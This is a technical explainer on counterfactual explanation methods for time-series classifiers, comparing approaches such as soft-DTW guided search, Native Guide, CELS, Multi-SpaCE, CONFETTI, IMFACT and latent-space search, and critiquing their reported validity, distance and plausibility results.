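Here a₁ to a_n are the costs of the matchings, and γ sets the amount of smoothing. For two matchings with costs of 1 and 2, the soft minimum is 0.69 at γ = 1 and almost exactly 1 at γ = 0.1. The gradient is an average over all matchings, each weighted in proportion to e^(−a/γ), where a is its cost. At γ = 1, the two matchings have weights of 73% and 27%, which change gradually as the costs change.

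Two series of four points already have 63 permitted matchings, and the number grows exponentially with length. The algorithm avoids listing them by filling in a table with one cell for each pair of points:

r_{i,j} = (x_i − y_j)² + min^γ(r_{i−1,j}, r_{i,j−1}, r_{i−1,j−1})

The last cell holds the soft-DTW value, and a second pass backward through the table gives the gradient.

Cuturi and Blondel also trained neural networks to predict the second part of a series from the first. Networks trained with soft-DTW often predicted sharp changes better than those trained with a Euclidean loss. This is encouraging for heartbeats, which contain sharp changes, but the experiment tested forecasts rather than counterfactuals.

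### Pulling the counterfactual toward ten real series

Kostrzewa and colleagues built soft-DTW into a counterfactual search. Their loss is

L = L_prox + L_sparse + λ · (L_valid + L_DTW)

For a series with one channel and T points, the four terms are:

- L_prox = (1/T) · (δ₁² + … + δ_T²), the squared L2 distance per point
- L_sparse = (1/T) · (|δ₁| + … + |δ_T|), the L1 distance per point
- L_valid = max(0, τ − p), where p is the classifier's probability for the target class and τ is a chosen threshold
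- L_DTW, the average soft-DTW value between the counterfactual and its k guides, which are the k target-class series nearest to the original

The default settings are k = 10, λ = 1 and γ = 1. The search runs for a fixed number of steps and leaves the classifier unchanged. Once p exceeds τ, L_valid is zero, so the classifier's jagged gradient no longer contributes. The remaining steps only balance closeness to the original against closeness to the ten guides.

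Minimizing L_DTW alone gives a barycenter of the ten guides under soft-DTW, a kind of average that Cuturi and Blondel studied earlier. The method therefore resembles TimeX, but its template depends on the individual input and allows for shifts in time.

The soft-DTW term is also much stronger than the two distance terms, because it sums costs along the series, while the distance terms are divided by T. For a point in a 96-point heartbeat that lies 0.1 from its original value and 0.1 from the matching values in the guides, the slope of the soft-DTW term is about 0.2, compared with only about 0.002 for L_prox and 0.01 for L_sparse. Most points will therefore move toward the guides, whether or not those points affect the prediction.

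This strong pull probably suppresses the oscillations, because jitter now moves the counterfactual away from ten real series whose random noise largely cancels in the average. DTW itself is not especially sensitive to high frequencies, since on a flat stretch it penalizes jitter about as much as the squared L2 distance does.

Soft-DTW can still smooth peaks. Even if the counterfactual exactly equals a guide, the loss gives some weight to matchings that pair the top of a peak with lower points beside it, which pulls the top down. With γ = 1, a matching whose total distance is 0.5 greater than the best one's still gets 61% as much weight. That is a lot of averaging when typical DTW distances are below 1, as they were in most of the tests. Kostrzewa and colleagues did not compare different values of γ.

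They compared values of k and λ on three datasets, CBF, TwoLeadECG and GunPoint. Raising k from 5 to 20 made the counterfactuals farther from the original, less plausible and slower to compute. The lowest λ they tried, 1, worked best, so a lower value might work better. These three datasets are also among the eight in the final test, which may slightly bias that test in the method's favor.

### Results on eight datasets

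The final test used a convolutional classifier and compared the soft-DTW method with M-CELS and with Glacier, which searches an autoencoder's latent space. The table omits Glacier, and each cell lists the soft-DTW result first and the M-CELS result second. The DTW column gives the average distance to the ten nearest target-class series.

| Dataset | Validity | L2 | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 1.000 / 0.226 | 1.071 / 0.486 | 0.194 / 2.402 |
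| TwoLeadECG | 1.000 / 0.970 | 0.214 / 0.119 | 0.016 / 0.302 |
| GunPoint | 0.975 / 0.425 | 0.491 / 0.074 | 0.155 / 2.317 |
| Earthquakes | 1.000 / 0.174 | 2.441 / 1.167 | 0.775 / 0.288 |
| Coffee | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.489 / 0.183 | 0.064 / 0.423 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 1.000 / 0.466 | 0.222 / 0.091 | 0.015 / 0.369 |
| Cricket | 1.000 / 0.194 | 12.210 / 2.636 | 0.810 / 65.924 |
| Epilepsy | 1.000 / 0.272 | 3.138 / 1.623 | 3.445 / 19.213 |

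The soft-DTW method almost always changed the class, with a validity between 0.975 and 1.000. Its edits were larger than M-CELS's on every dataset. On CBF, its counterfactuals were about twice as far from the original series in L2 distance as M-CELS's, but only about a twelfth as far from the target class in DTW distance.

M-CELS's failures partly explain the gap in L2. Kostrzewa and colleagues average the distances over all series, including those whose class did not change, and a failed edit can be very small. The comparison is fairer on the Coffee dataset, where both methods had a validity of 1.000. The soft-DTW edits there were 2.7 times as large as M-CELS's, but the edited series were less than a sixth as far from the target class in DTW distance.

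The DTW column is weak evidence of plausibility because the method minimizes nearly the same quantity. The loss averages soft-DTW over ten target-class neighbors, and the score averages ordinary DTW over ten such neighbors. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that a good score is therefore expected, but they consider the size of the improvement notable. The low values do confirm that the optimization works. The Isolation Forest score in the same test is more independent because it is not part of the loss.

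Kostrzewa and colleagues write in their paper and on their project page that their method has the best DTW score on all datasets, but M-CELS scored better on Earthquakes, with 0.288 against their 0.775. M-CELS changed the class of only 17% of the Earthquakes series, so most of its outputs were close to target-class series but were not classified as the target class. The two classes may look alike under DTW. The classifier was also least accurate on this dataset, at 78%.

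The published examples look better than the metrics alone indicate. On CBF, whose three classes are simple geometric shapes, the soft-DTW counterfactual takes on the shape of the target class, while the other two methods make small changes that resemble adversarial attacks. On TwoLeadECG, the soft-DTW method reproduces the target class's prominent peak, but so does M-CELS, with more focused changes. The test did not measure roughness or frequency content, so it cannot show how completely the oscillations disappear.

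### Long series and classes with several shapes

The amount of computation soft-DTW needs grows with the square of the series length. Comparing two 96-point heartbeats takes a table of 9,216 cells, and comparing two 1,197-point series from Cricket takes about 1.4 million. The search fills ten such tables at every step and starts again for each new series. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) avoids the repeated search by training a model once to propose edits, but it again penalizes the size of the edit with a combination of L1 and L2.

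The method also assumes that the target class has a consistent shape. Suppose six of the ten guides have a peak of 2 at some point and the other four have a trough of −1 there. If DTW cannot match the peak or the trough with similar values nearby, the sum of squared differences is smallest at the average, 0.8, a value that none of the ten series has at that point. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that aligning with neighbors can produce a pattern that does not coherently represent a varied class.

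Choosing the nearest series reduces this risk only if enough of them share a shape. The Coffee dataset has just 56 series in two classes, so ten guides are a large part of either class. A smaller k would mix fewer shapes. With k = 1, the search would pull the whole series toward a single recorded example, and it may then be simpler to copy the part of that example that matters.

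## How does copying real subsequences keep an edit realistic, and when does it fail?

Native Guide, introduced by Delaney and colleagues in 2020, copies a stretch of one real series into another. Every value in the result comes from a recording, and so does every step between neighboring values, except at the joins at either end of the copied stretch. The search therefore adds no jitter of its own. The method still gives poor results when the two series don't fit together at the joins, when their peaks come at different times, when the target class has few examples, or when the classifier's decision depends on the whole series.

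### How Native Guide builds a counterfactual

Native Guide first retrieves the input's nearest unlike neighbor by Euclidean distance. It then finds the stretch that matters most to the classifier, using a class activation map. This map requires a network that averages over time just before its output. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces several curves A₁(t), A₂(t), and so on. Apart from a constant, the score for a class is the average over time of

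M(t) = w₁ · A₁(t) + w₂ · A₂(t) + …

where w₁, w₂, … are the network's weights for that class. The curve M is the class activation map, and a high value at time t means that this part of the series added a lot to the score. For other classifiers, Delaney and colleagues suggest SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input value contributed to a prediction.

Native Guide then copies the neighbor's values for a short, highly weighted stretch into the same positions in the input and runs the classifier on the result. If the class has not changed, it lengthens the stretch and tries again. For example, copying ten points might raise the probability of infarction from 0.1 to 0.3, and copying fourteen might raise it to 0.52, which changes the class and ends the search.

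In the worst case, the stretch grows to the full length of the series and the result is the neighbor itself. The method therefore always finds a counterfactual, as long as the classifier assigns the neighbor and the input to different classes. It can give more than one explanation of a prediction by starting again from the second-nearest neighbor.

One published example comes from the Coffee dataset, which contains light spectra of Arabica and Robusta beans. The copied stretch lies in a part of the spectrum that carries information about caffeine content, which is lower in Arabica. A chemist could interpret that edit much more easily than small changes at 286 separate points.

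Delaney and colleagues also describe a variant that averages the input and the neighbor after aligning them with DTW. *M-CELS* and *TX-Gen* (Huang, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2024) both describe Native Guide as this averaging method, so results published under the name Native Guide may come from different algorithms.

### What the two experiments tested

Delaney and colleagues ran both experiments on five UCR datasets with the same kind of convolutional network. They compared Native Guide with the unedited nearest unlike neighbor and with a search that minimized the Wachter loss.

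The first experiment measured distance from the original series. Under L1 and L2, the counterfactuals from both Native Guide and the Wachter-style search were significantly closer to the original than the neighbor was. But under L∞, the Wachter-style counterfactuals were consistently farther away than the neighbor, probably because they contained tall spikes.

The second experiment used outlier detectors to check the counterfactuals. The table gives the percentage that each detector flagged, first for the Wachter-style search and then for Native Guide. The last column uses the matrix profile, which lists the distance from each short window of a series to the most similar window elsewhere.

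| Dataset | Isolation Forest | LOF | One-class SVM | One-class SVM on matrix profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 15 / 9 | 9 / 0 | 69 / 50 | 61 / 34 |
| Chinatown | 48 / 37 | 11 / 0 | 44 / 7 | 87 / 22 |
| Coffee | 41 / 37 | 4 / 4 | 25 / 14 | 43 / 21 |
| ECG200 | 28 / 26 | 22 / 2 | 50 / 16 | 44 / 13 |
| GunPoint | 23 / 20 | 19 / 23 | 18 / 11 | 57 / 30 |

Native Guide did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons. On ECG200, the one-class SVM flagged 50% of the Wachter-style counterfactuals and 16% of Native Guide's. On GunPoint, LOF flagged 19% of the Wachter-style counterfactuals and 23% of Native Guide's, a difference of about six series out of 150. Some other gaps are just as small. On Coffee, which has 28 test series, the difference between 41% and 37% is one series.

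The absolute rates are hard to interpret because Delaney and colleagues don't report how often the detectors flag real test series. Isolation Forest flagged 26% of Native Guide's ECG200 counterfactuals and LOF flagged 2% of the same curves, so at least one of these detectors is badly calibrated for this purpose.

The baseline also limits what we can conclude about gradient search from the experiments. It used an L1-type distance and no gradients, so gradients did not cause its spikes. Its optimizer, Nelder–Mead, keeps 97 candidate series for a 96-point beat and repeatedly replaces the one with the highest loss, usually by reflecting it through the center of the others. Nelder–Mead works poorly with so many variables, so it may have added irregularities to the spikes that an L1 distance favors.

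In the experiments, copying real subsequences gave fewer outliers than searching over raw values with an L1-type distance. A comparison with gradient descent under an L2 distance would have tested more directly whether copying removes the fine oscillations described earlier.

### A jump at each join

In *Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series*, Schlegel, Rauscher and Keim (2024) point out that exchanging segments leaves cuts in the series, which can make the result implausible. For example, if two six-point series both rise by 0.1 per step but the neighbor lies 0.8 lower, copying the neighbor's points 3 and 4 makes the edited series fall by 0.7 from point 2 to point 3 and rise by 0.9 from point 4 to point 5.

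| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Neighbor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Counterfactual | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The counterfactual falls by 0.7 between points 2 and 3 and rises by 0.9 between points 4 and 5, although neither source contains a step larger than 0.1. In general, the step at the first join is the original step plus the gap between the two series there, here 0.1 + (−0.8) = −0.7. The step at the second join is the original step minus the gap, here 0.1 − (−0.8) = 0.9.

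The jumps depend only on the gaps at the two ends of the stretch, so a join is smooth wherever the two curves cross. Native Guide doesn't account for these gaps because it chooses the stretch by its activation weights. A 96-point beat has only 4,560 stretches of two or more points, so a program could try them all and prioritize those that start and end near a crossing.

Shifting the copied stretch up by 0.8 would also close both gaps, but in this example it would restore the original values and cancel the edit. Shifting can't repair the join when a difference in level is what separates the classes, as with a raised segment in a heartbeat.

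A third remedy is to fade from one series into the other. If the neighbor's share rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps, the switch contributes −0.2 at each step instead of −0.8 at once. Adding the original's rise of 0.1 per step gives four steps of −0.1, which are no steeper than the original's.

The outlier rates above probably understate this problem. A detector that treats a beat as one point in 96-dimensional space may barely respond to two odd steps if the other values are ordinary, but a cardiologist would see them immediately on the curve.

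### When the neighbor is a poor donor

Copying can produce an unrealistic series even when both joins are smooth. For example, an original might have a spike at point 3, (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a neighbor the same spike at point 5, (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0). Copying points 4 to 6 from the neighbor into the original gives (0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 0), which has two spikes. Copying points 2 to 4 instead gives a flat line. The two series have equal values at both ends of each copied stretch, so neither result contains an unusual step at a join.

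Retrieving the neighbor by Euclidean distance makes such cases less likely, because it favors series whose peaks occur at the same time. DTW would make them more likely, because it can match peaks that are shifted in time, and the copying step doesn't realign them.

Copying can also fail when the target class is rare. Schlegel and colleagues list 292, 177, 19, 10 and 2 training series for the five classes in ECG5000, so an explanation that targets the smallest class can copy from only two heartbeats. The nearer of the two may still be far from the input, which makes large gaps at the joins more likely. If the target class has no examples, there is nothing to copy, and tscf_eval, a software library with its own version of a later copying method, prints a warning and returns the original series.

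Published results disagree on whether Native Guide has trouble on datasets with many classes. *Info-CELS* reports that Native Guide changed the class for only 56% of series in CBF, which has three classes, and 14% in Plane, which has seven. *Multi-SpaCE* (Refoyo and Luengo, 2025) reports 100% on both. *Info-CELS* suggests poor class activation maps as the cause, but a poor map should only make the copied stretch longer, since the method can keep extending it until it has copied the whole neighbor. It seems more likely that the low figures come from a different variant of the method or from code that stops copying too early.

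A decision that rests on a global trend exposes a deeper limit. Imagine a classifier that calls a series "rising" or "falling" according to the slope of the straight line that fits it best. The original has nine values, from −4 up to 4, and its neighbor runs from 4 down to −4. No stretch shorter than six points changes the class. Copying the first six gives

4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, 2, 3, 4

The fitted slope is now slightly negative, so the counterfactual is valid. But the curve falls, jumps by 3 and rises again, so people wouldn't describe it as a falling series. Tilting the whole line slightly would explain the decision better, but copying a stretch can't produce that change.

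Periodic signals are also difficult. In FordA, the classes differ in their frequencies, which are present throughout the series. Refoyo and Luengo found that Native Guide's edits there had an average L2 norm of 13.66. That is more than half the norm of a whole series, which is about 22.4 for FordA's 500 points and standard deviation of 1. For some pairs of classes, there may be no short subsequence that changes the prediction from one class to the other when copied.

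### Learned masks that fade between two series

CELS, introduced in 2023, replaces the single stretch with a mask θ that has one weight between 0 and 1 for every time point. The counterfactual is a blend of the input and its nearest unlike neighbor, here called n:

x′_t = (1 − θ_t) · x_t + θ_t · n_t

A weight of 0 keeps the original value and a weight of 1 copies the neighbor's. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimize

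λ · (1 − p) + (1/T) · (θ₁ + … + θ_T) + (1/T) · [(θ₁ − θ₂)² + … + (θ_{T−1} − θ_T)²]

where p is the probability of the target class. The second term keeps the mask small and the third keeps it smooth. In the published experiments, λ was 1. With more than two classes, the target is the one to which the classifier gives the second-highest probability.

The search still uses the classifier's jagged gradient, but blending with the neighbor limits the noise it can add. The slope of p with respect to θ_t is the classifier's slope at that point multiplied by n_t − x_t, so the gradient has little effect on the mask where the two series nearly agree. The edit is θ_t · (n_t − x_t) and can never push a value past the neighbor's. If both series equal 0.5 at some point, no mask can create a spike there.

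The smoothness term softens the edges of a copied stretch only slightly. Suppose the classifier requires a full copy over one stretch and is unaffected by the points around it. An abrupt edge from 0 to 1 adds 1/T to the loss. Inserting one weight of 0.25 changes the smoothness term to (0.25² + 0.75²)/T = 0.625/T but adds 0.25/T to the size term, for a total of 0.875/T. This edge has the lowest possible loss, yet it still leaves a jump of three-quarters of the gap between the series. A wider fade would need a larger coefficient on the smoothness term.

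After the search, CELS rounds every weight above a threshold up to 1 and all others down to 0. This reduces the number of changed points but brings back the joins at the edges, and the search never tested the rounded series. On the seven datasets in *Info-CELS*, CELS changed the class for only 50% to 82% of the series.

Info-CELS leaves out the rounding. It changed the predicted class of every series in all seven datasets, and in the published examples its counterfactuals have fewer abrupt changes than those from CELS. Three outlier detectors flagged a smaller share of Info-CELS's counterfactuals in 15 of 21 comparisons and the same share in the other six. The share flagged by one of these detectors, a one-class SVM, fell from 75% to 38% on CBF and from 18% to 13% on ECG200. However, Info-CELS changes more points than CELS does, because few of its weights are exactly zero.

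M-CELS applies the idea to series with several channels and learns a separate mask for each channel. It keeps weights above 0.5 and sets the others to 0. This is a compromise between the other two methods, and the edited series jumps by at least half the gap wherever the mask drops to 0. Setting weights to 0 can also undo a change of class, which may be one reason Kostrzewa and colleagues found low validity for M-CELS on most of their datasets.

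Soft masks don't solve misalignment either. If one series has a spike at point 3 and the other has one at point 5, blending them with equal weights of 0.5 gives (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, 0). Both half-height spikes are artifacts, even though the mask is smooth.

### Evolutionary search over contiguous stretches

If each of 96 points can keep its value or take the neighbor's, there are 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible masks. Evolutionary methods search this space without gradients, so they also work with classifiers such as decision trees. They differ mainly in what they evolve.

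TSEvo (2022) evolves whole series and scores them on proximity, sparsity and plausibility together. Its mutations favor contiguous changes only indirectly. Refoyo and Luengo describe it as slow and often unsuccessful because it has to search over so many values.

In TX-Gen, by Huang and colleagues, each candidate consists of three whole numbers, which give the start and end of a single stretch and the index of a reference series. TX-Gen picks reference series for which the classifier's output probabilities resemble those for the input, regardless of the series' shapes. Instead of copying the reference, it fills the stretch with the output of a simple autoregressive model, which predicts each value from earlier ones. Refoyo and Luengo doubt that such a model is flexible enough for complex signals.

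Their own method, Sub-SpaCE, lies in between. It copies from the nearest unlike neighbor but allows several stretches. A mask of the points to copy scores higher when the target-class probability is high, and lower when it changes many points, uses many stretches, or raises the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on real series. It also receives a large penalty if the class does not change. Mutations only lengthen or shorten existing stretches, which keeps the changes together.

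The penalty for using s stretches is (s / (T/2))^0.25. For a 96-point beat, this is 0.38 for one stretch, 0.45 for two and 0.50 for three. This penalty has a weight of 0.4, and the share of changed points has a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the other terms, a second stretch is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the number of changed points by more than about nine.

This flexibility can make an edit smaller without making it more realistic. In the rising-and-falling example, a mask with two stretches needs to copy only the first and last points. The result is

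4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, −4

which the classifier calls falling because the end points have the greatest influence on the fitted slope. Two points change instead of six, but the series now has a large jump at either end. Only the autoencoder term could steer the search away from this solution, since nothing else in the score measures how well the pieces fit together.

Multi-SpaCE extends the method to several channels and removes the need to choose the weights in advance. It returns a set of counterfactuals for the user to choose from, each better than any other in at least one respect. The search evolves 100 masks for 75 generations, with each mask covering the same time points in every channel. For the next 25 generations, it deletes unnecessary stretches channel by channel.

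Refoyo and Luengo tested it on 25 datasets, and it changed the predicted class every time. On 13 of the 15 single-channel datasets, its edits had a smaller average L2 norm than Native Guide's. The difference was largest on long or periodic series, such as FordA (7.29 against 13.66) and HandOutlines (0.57 against 2.45).

Multi-SpaCE's plausibility results are less convincing. Among six methods on the single-channel datasets, it ranked second under Isolation Forest, fourth under an autoencoder and fifth under LOF. The autoencoder result is surprising because low reconstruction error is one of the search's goals. However, the scores cover only valid counterfactuals, and several of the methods ranked above it found them for far fewer series, so those methods may have been judged on easier cases.

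Among other copying methods, AB-CF replaces windows of a fixed length, and SETS copies from a catalog of shapelets, the short shapes that best separate the classes. Time-CF fills such shapes with the output of a trained generator.

### CONFETTI: copy a window, then undo what is unnecessary

Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, combine Native Guide with evolutionary search. Their method, CONFETTI, is meant for series with several channels and has four stages:

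1. Find the nearest unlike neighbor that the classifier assigns to its class with a probability of at least θ, a threshold set by the user.
2. Use the neighbor's class activation map to find the window with the largest total weight, starting with a length of two.
3. Copy that window in all channels, and lengthen it until the target class reaches the probability θ.
4. Within the window, evolve masks that decide separately for each time point and channel whether to keep the copied value. The search aims for high confidence, few changes and a small distance from the original, and it tries shorter windows as long as they still work.

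The final step chooses one result by weighting confidence by α and sparsity by 1 − α. Paredes Cetina and colleagues prove that this result never changes more values than the plain copy from stage 3, because all later changes stay within the copied window.

The CONFETTI experiments used seven datasets and two networks, and the table gives averages for the convolutional network. CoMTE is the channel-swapping method of Ates and colleagues, and both CONFETTI rows use α = 0.5. The plausibility score is meant to measure how many of a counterfactual's five nearest real series belong to its predicted class.

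| Method | Validity | Share of values unchanged | L2 | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 0.93 | 0.54 | 27.24 | 0.99 |
| SETS | 0.77 | 0.02 | 56.79 | 0.99 |
| TSEvo | 0.80 | 0.01 | 56.50 | 0.99 |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 16.83 | 0.99 |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 19.78 | 0.99 |

CONFETTI changed the predicted class every time and left more than 80% of the values unchanged. Raising the required confidence θ from 0.51 to 0.95 reduced the unchanged share by only four percentage points. TSEvo changed 99% of the values, so evolutionary search does not produce small edits by itself. The results depend heavily on which changes a method allows.

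The plausibility column doesn't help in choosing between the methods, because every method scored 0.99, whether it changed a fifth of the values or nearly all of them. The score also depends only on the classes of the nearest real series, so it would not reveal a jagged join.

This gap matters for CONFETTI in particular, because its last stage can choose single points. Paredes Cetina and colleagues consider its results plausible by design because every value comes from the input or the neighbor. But a random mask over a 20-point window switches between the two series nine or ten times per channel on average. If the series differ by 0.8, each switch adds a jump of about that size, and the counterfactual becomes a sawtooth made of real values. The search usually removes many of these changes, but none of its three goals favors one block of five points over five separate ones. Sub-SpaCE's penalty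 on the number of stretches would address this.

### IMFACT: swapping oscillations instead of time windows

Cutting a series into time segments suits vibration data poorly, because a fault may show up as a stronger oscillation at one frequency throughout the recording. *IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, August 2026) therefore divides the series into oscillations and swaps those instead.

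They use empirical mode decomposition. The procedure draws one smooth curve through the local peaks of a series and another through its local troughs, then subtracts the average of the two curves. Repeating this leaves the fastest oscillation in the series. The procedure subtracts that oscillation from the series and starts again on the remainder, until only a slow trend, called the residual, is left. The series is then the sum of its oscillations and the residual:

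x = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K + r

with c₁ the fastest oscillation and c_K the slowest.

IMFACT decomposes the input and its nearest unlike neighbor into oscillations and a residual. It replaces one of the input's oscillations with the neighbor's oscillation of the same rank, adds the parts back together and runs the classifier on the result. If the class has not changed, it replaces another oscillation. The recommended version starts with the pair whose frequency content differs most and takes oscillations from three neighbors in turn. It always keeps the input's residual.

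Each swapped component runs the full length of the series, so the edited series has no joins. If a faulty motor vibrates like a healthy one except for a stronger fast component, swapping c₁ alone could produce a convincing fault signal. Native Guide would instead insert a burst of faulty vibration into a healthy recording. But IMFACT changes practically every point, so a reader has to compare the components instead of looking for the explanation in one part of the curve.

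Schlegel and colleagues tested the method on 50 series each from FaultDetectionA, which contains vibrations from an electric drive, and FruitFlies, which contains recordings of wing beats. In the table, the in-range column gives the share of values within the range observed for the target class. The last column shows how well the counterfactual preserves the original's autocorrelation, the relation between successive values.

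| Dataset and method | Validity | L2 | Points changed | In range | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaultDetectionA: IMFACT | 100% | 18.86 | 100% | 0.939 | 0.685 |
| FaultDetectionA: Native Guide | 100% | 20.84 | 59% | 0.922 | 0.837 |
| FaultDetectionA: Glacier | 100% | 8.79 | 100% | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| FaultDetectionA: Wachter | 58% | 14.75 | 100% | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| FruitFlies: IMFACT | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.984 | 0.987 |
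| FruitFlies: Native Guide | 100% | 0.87 | 55% | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| FruitFlies: Glacier | 36% | 3.55 | 100% | 0.198 | 0.174 |
| FruitFlies: Wachter | 30% | 1.07 | 100% | 0.959 | 0.985 |

IMFACT and Native Guide were the only methods that always changed the class on both datasets. IMFACT took less than half a second per series, while Native Guide took about 7 seconds on FaultDetectionA and, in one run, 112 seconds on FruitFlies.

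The evidence that IMFACT's edits are more realistic is weaker. On FaultDetectionA, IMFACT preserved autocorrelation worst of all four methods, although keeping the temporal structure was a main reason for swapping oscillations. On FruitFlies, it was almost level with Native Guide. The range check is also easy to pass, because a signal can stay within the usual limits and still look nothing like a vibration. The tests included no outlier detector and no human judges.

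The paper is also inconsistent about which settings are best. In the abstract and conclusion, Schlegel and colleagues favor a version that first swaps the oscillations whose variance differs most between the classes. In their results, that version is by far the slowest and makes the largest edits, with an average L2 of 25.49 on FaultDetectionA against 13.48 for the best version. In their comparison of settings, the recommended version had an L2 of 16.24 and an autocorrelation score of 0.802 on FaultDetectionA, both better than IMFACT's in the table above. That autocorrelation score is still below Native Guide's.

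Alignment is still a problem, now between oscillations. The input's third-fastest oscillation may not have the same physical cause as the neighbor's third-fastest, because the decomposition can split one vibration across two components or merge two into one. When one series has fewer oscillations than the other, IMFACT fills in the missing ones with zeros, but Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that this does not solve the mismatch.

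Keeping the residual preserves the original's slow drift, which helps when the drift is unrelated to the class. But IMFACT therefore can't explain a decision based on that drift. The rising line from −4 to 4 has no peaks or troughs, so all of it is residual. IMFACT would have nothing to swap and would report a failure, while Native Guide would return its valid but broken curve.

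## How does searching in an autoencoder's latent space suppress noise?

Copying methods can only combine pieces of existing recordings, but an autoencoder trained on those recordings can also produce new series that resemble them. Its encoder E turns a series x into a list of numbers z = E(x), called the latent vector, and its decoder D turns z back into a series. Training adjusts both networks until D(E(x)) is close to x for the training series.

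A counterfactual search can then change z instead of x. The decoder produces every candidate, so noise it can't produce never appears. How much noise this keeps out depends on the decoder. Tests of Glacier, the best-known method of this kind, have given conflicting results on whether it even changes the predicted class.

### Encode, descend, decode

LatentCF introduced this search in 2020, and LatentCF++ adapted it to time series with two classes a year later. LatentCF++ needs a trained classifier and a trained autoencoder, and leaves both unchanged:

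1. Encode the input as z = E(x).
2. Decode z and run the classifier on D(z), which gives the target class a probability p.
3. If p is below a threshold τ, usually 0.5, move z a small step in the direction that reduces (p − τ)².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p reaches τ or the allowed number of steps runs out, then return D(z).

The loss has no distance term, so the counterfactual stays near the original series only because the search starts there and stops once the class changes. LatentCF used plain gradient descent, which easily got stuck unless the step size was right. LatentCF++ uses Adam and checks that p has reached τ.

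### How the decoder filters the gradient

Let g be the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each value of the decoded series. Each step of a search on raw values would change the series by −ηg, where η is the step size. In a latent search, the change also depends on the decoder's Jacobian J, a table with one row per time point and one column per latent number. Each column shows how the decoded series changes when that latent number rises slightly.

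By the chain rule, the slopes for the latent numbers are Jᵀg. To get each one, multiply a column of J by g point by point and add up the results. The step in latent space is therefore Δz = −ηJᵀg, and the decoded series changes by about

D(z + Δz) − D(z) ≈ JΔz = −ηJJᵀg

The edit is now a combination of J's columns. If all the columns are smooth, the edit is smooth too, even when g is jagged. Any part of g that is orthogonal to every column has no effect on the edit.

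In the classifier with 100 weights, the weights alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 except at ten adjacent points, where they alternate between 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose a decoder has a single latent number, which raises or lowers only those ten points, all by the same amount. J then has one column, with a 1 at each of the ten points and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the weights gives 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.2 = 3. The ten weights are alternately 0.1 above and below 0.3, so the alternation cancels in the sum, and the other 90 weights are multiplied by 0.

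The search therefore raises the ten points equally and stops at a height of 0.63, where the score has risen by the required 1.9. This is the flat bump that was larger than other edits under L1, L2 and L∞, but this decoder can't produce any of those edits.

Real decoders can produce many patterns, some much more easily than others. For example, this decoder could have a second latent number that adds the alternation to all 100 points. If one unit of the first number changes the series by an L2 norm of 1, and one unit of the second changes it by only 0.1, then a latent step multiplies the alternation's size relative to the bump by 0.1² = 0.01, because the gradient passes through J twice. The alternation is a third as high as the bump in the raw gradient and one three-hundredth as high after the latent step.

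Adam weakens this effect. Both numbers initially move by the same amount, even though the second has less influence on the score, so only one factor of 0.1 remains. The alternation is then about 1/32 as high as the bump. Adam can't bring back a pattern that is missing from J, but it amplifies patterns that the decoder produces only faintly.

Researchers who work with images have extended this theory to exactly invertible decoders. They call the results diffeomorphic counterfactuals, because a diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Such a decoder can produce any series, so JJᵀ doesn't remove any direction of change completely, but it shrinks changes in directions where the data vary little. Suppose every latent number has a standard deviation of 1, while real series vary by 1 along the data manifold and by only 0.01 across it. The decoder then has to shrink changes across the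 manifold to 0.01 of their size. JJᵀ applies this factor twice, so a plain gradient step shrinks them to 0.0001. The search therefore follows the manifold closely if the model has learned the spread of the data correctly.

### What gets past the decoder

Unlike a typical autoencoder, the convolutional one in the LatentCF++ experiments has a latent vector longer than its input. Its encoder halves the length of the series twice and outputs 32 channels, so a 96-point heartbeat becomes 24 × 32 = 768 numbers, or eight for every time point. The autoencoder therefore can't be keeping noise out by having too few latent numbers to represent it.

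The decoder's design does block one kind of noise. To restore the original length, it repeats each value and then applies a convolution, and it does this twice. A series in which every value occurs twice in a row contains none of the fastest oscillation, which alternates between +1 and −1, because the two signs cancel within each pair. A convolution can't add a frequency that its input lacks. If the last layer is linear, this decoder therefore can't produce the alternation in the 100-weight example, except near the ends of the series. It can still produce an oscillation that repeats every four points, unless training has suppressed it.

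Smooth outputs can be unrealistic too. If the score in the example had to rise by 19 instead of 1.9, the one-number decoder would return a bump 6.3 high. That edit is just as smooth, but if no training series has a bump higher than 1, it lies far from the data. The Jacobian argument shows only that each step stays among the decoder's possible outputs. The decoder was trained on encodings of real series, but nothing in the LatentCF++ loss keeps z near those encodings.

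*Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* (Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues, 2026) presents CELT, a newer method that tries to give the search a more reliable target. CELT trains a latent space in which series of the desired class form clusters and other series lie farther away. It then uses those clusters to guide its edits, changing as few short segments as possible. It also works with classifiers that have no usable gradient.

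Reconstruction error is a separate problem. If z′ is the latent vector at the end of the search, the edit that a reader sees has two parts:

D(z′) − x = [D(z′) − D(E(x))] + [D(E(x)) − x]

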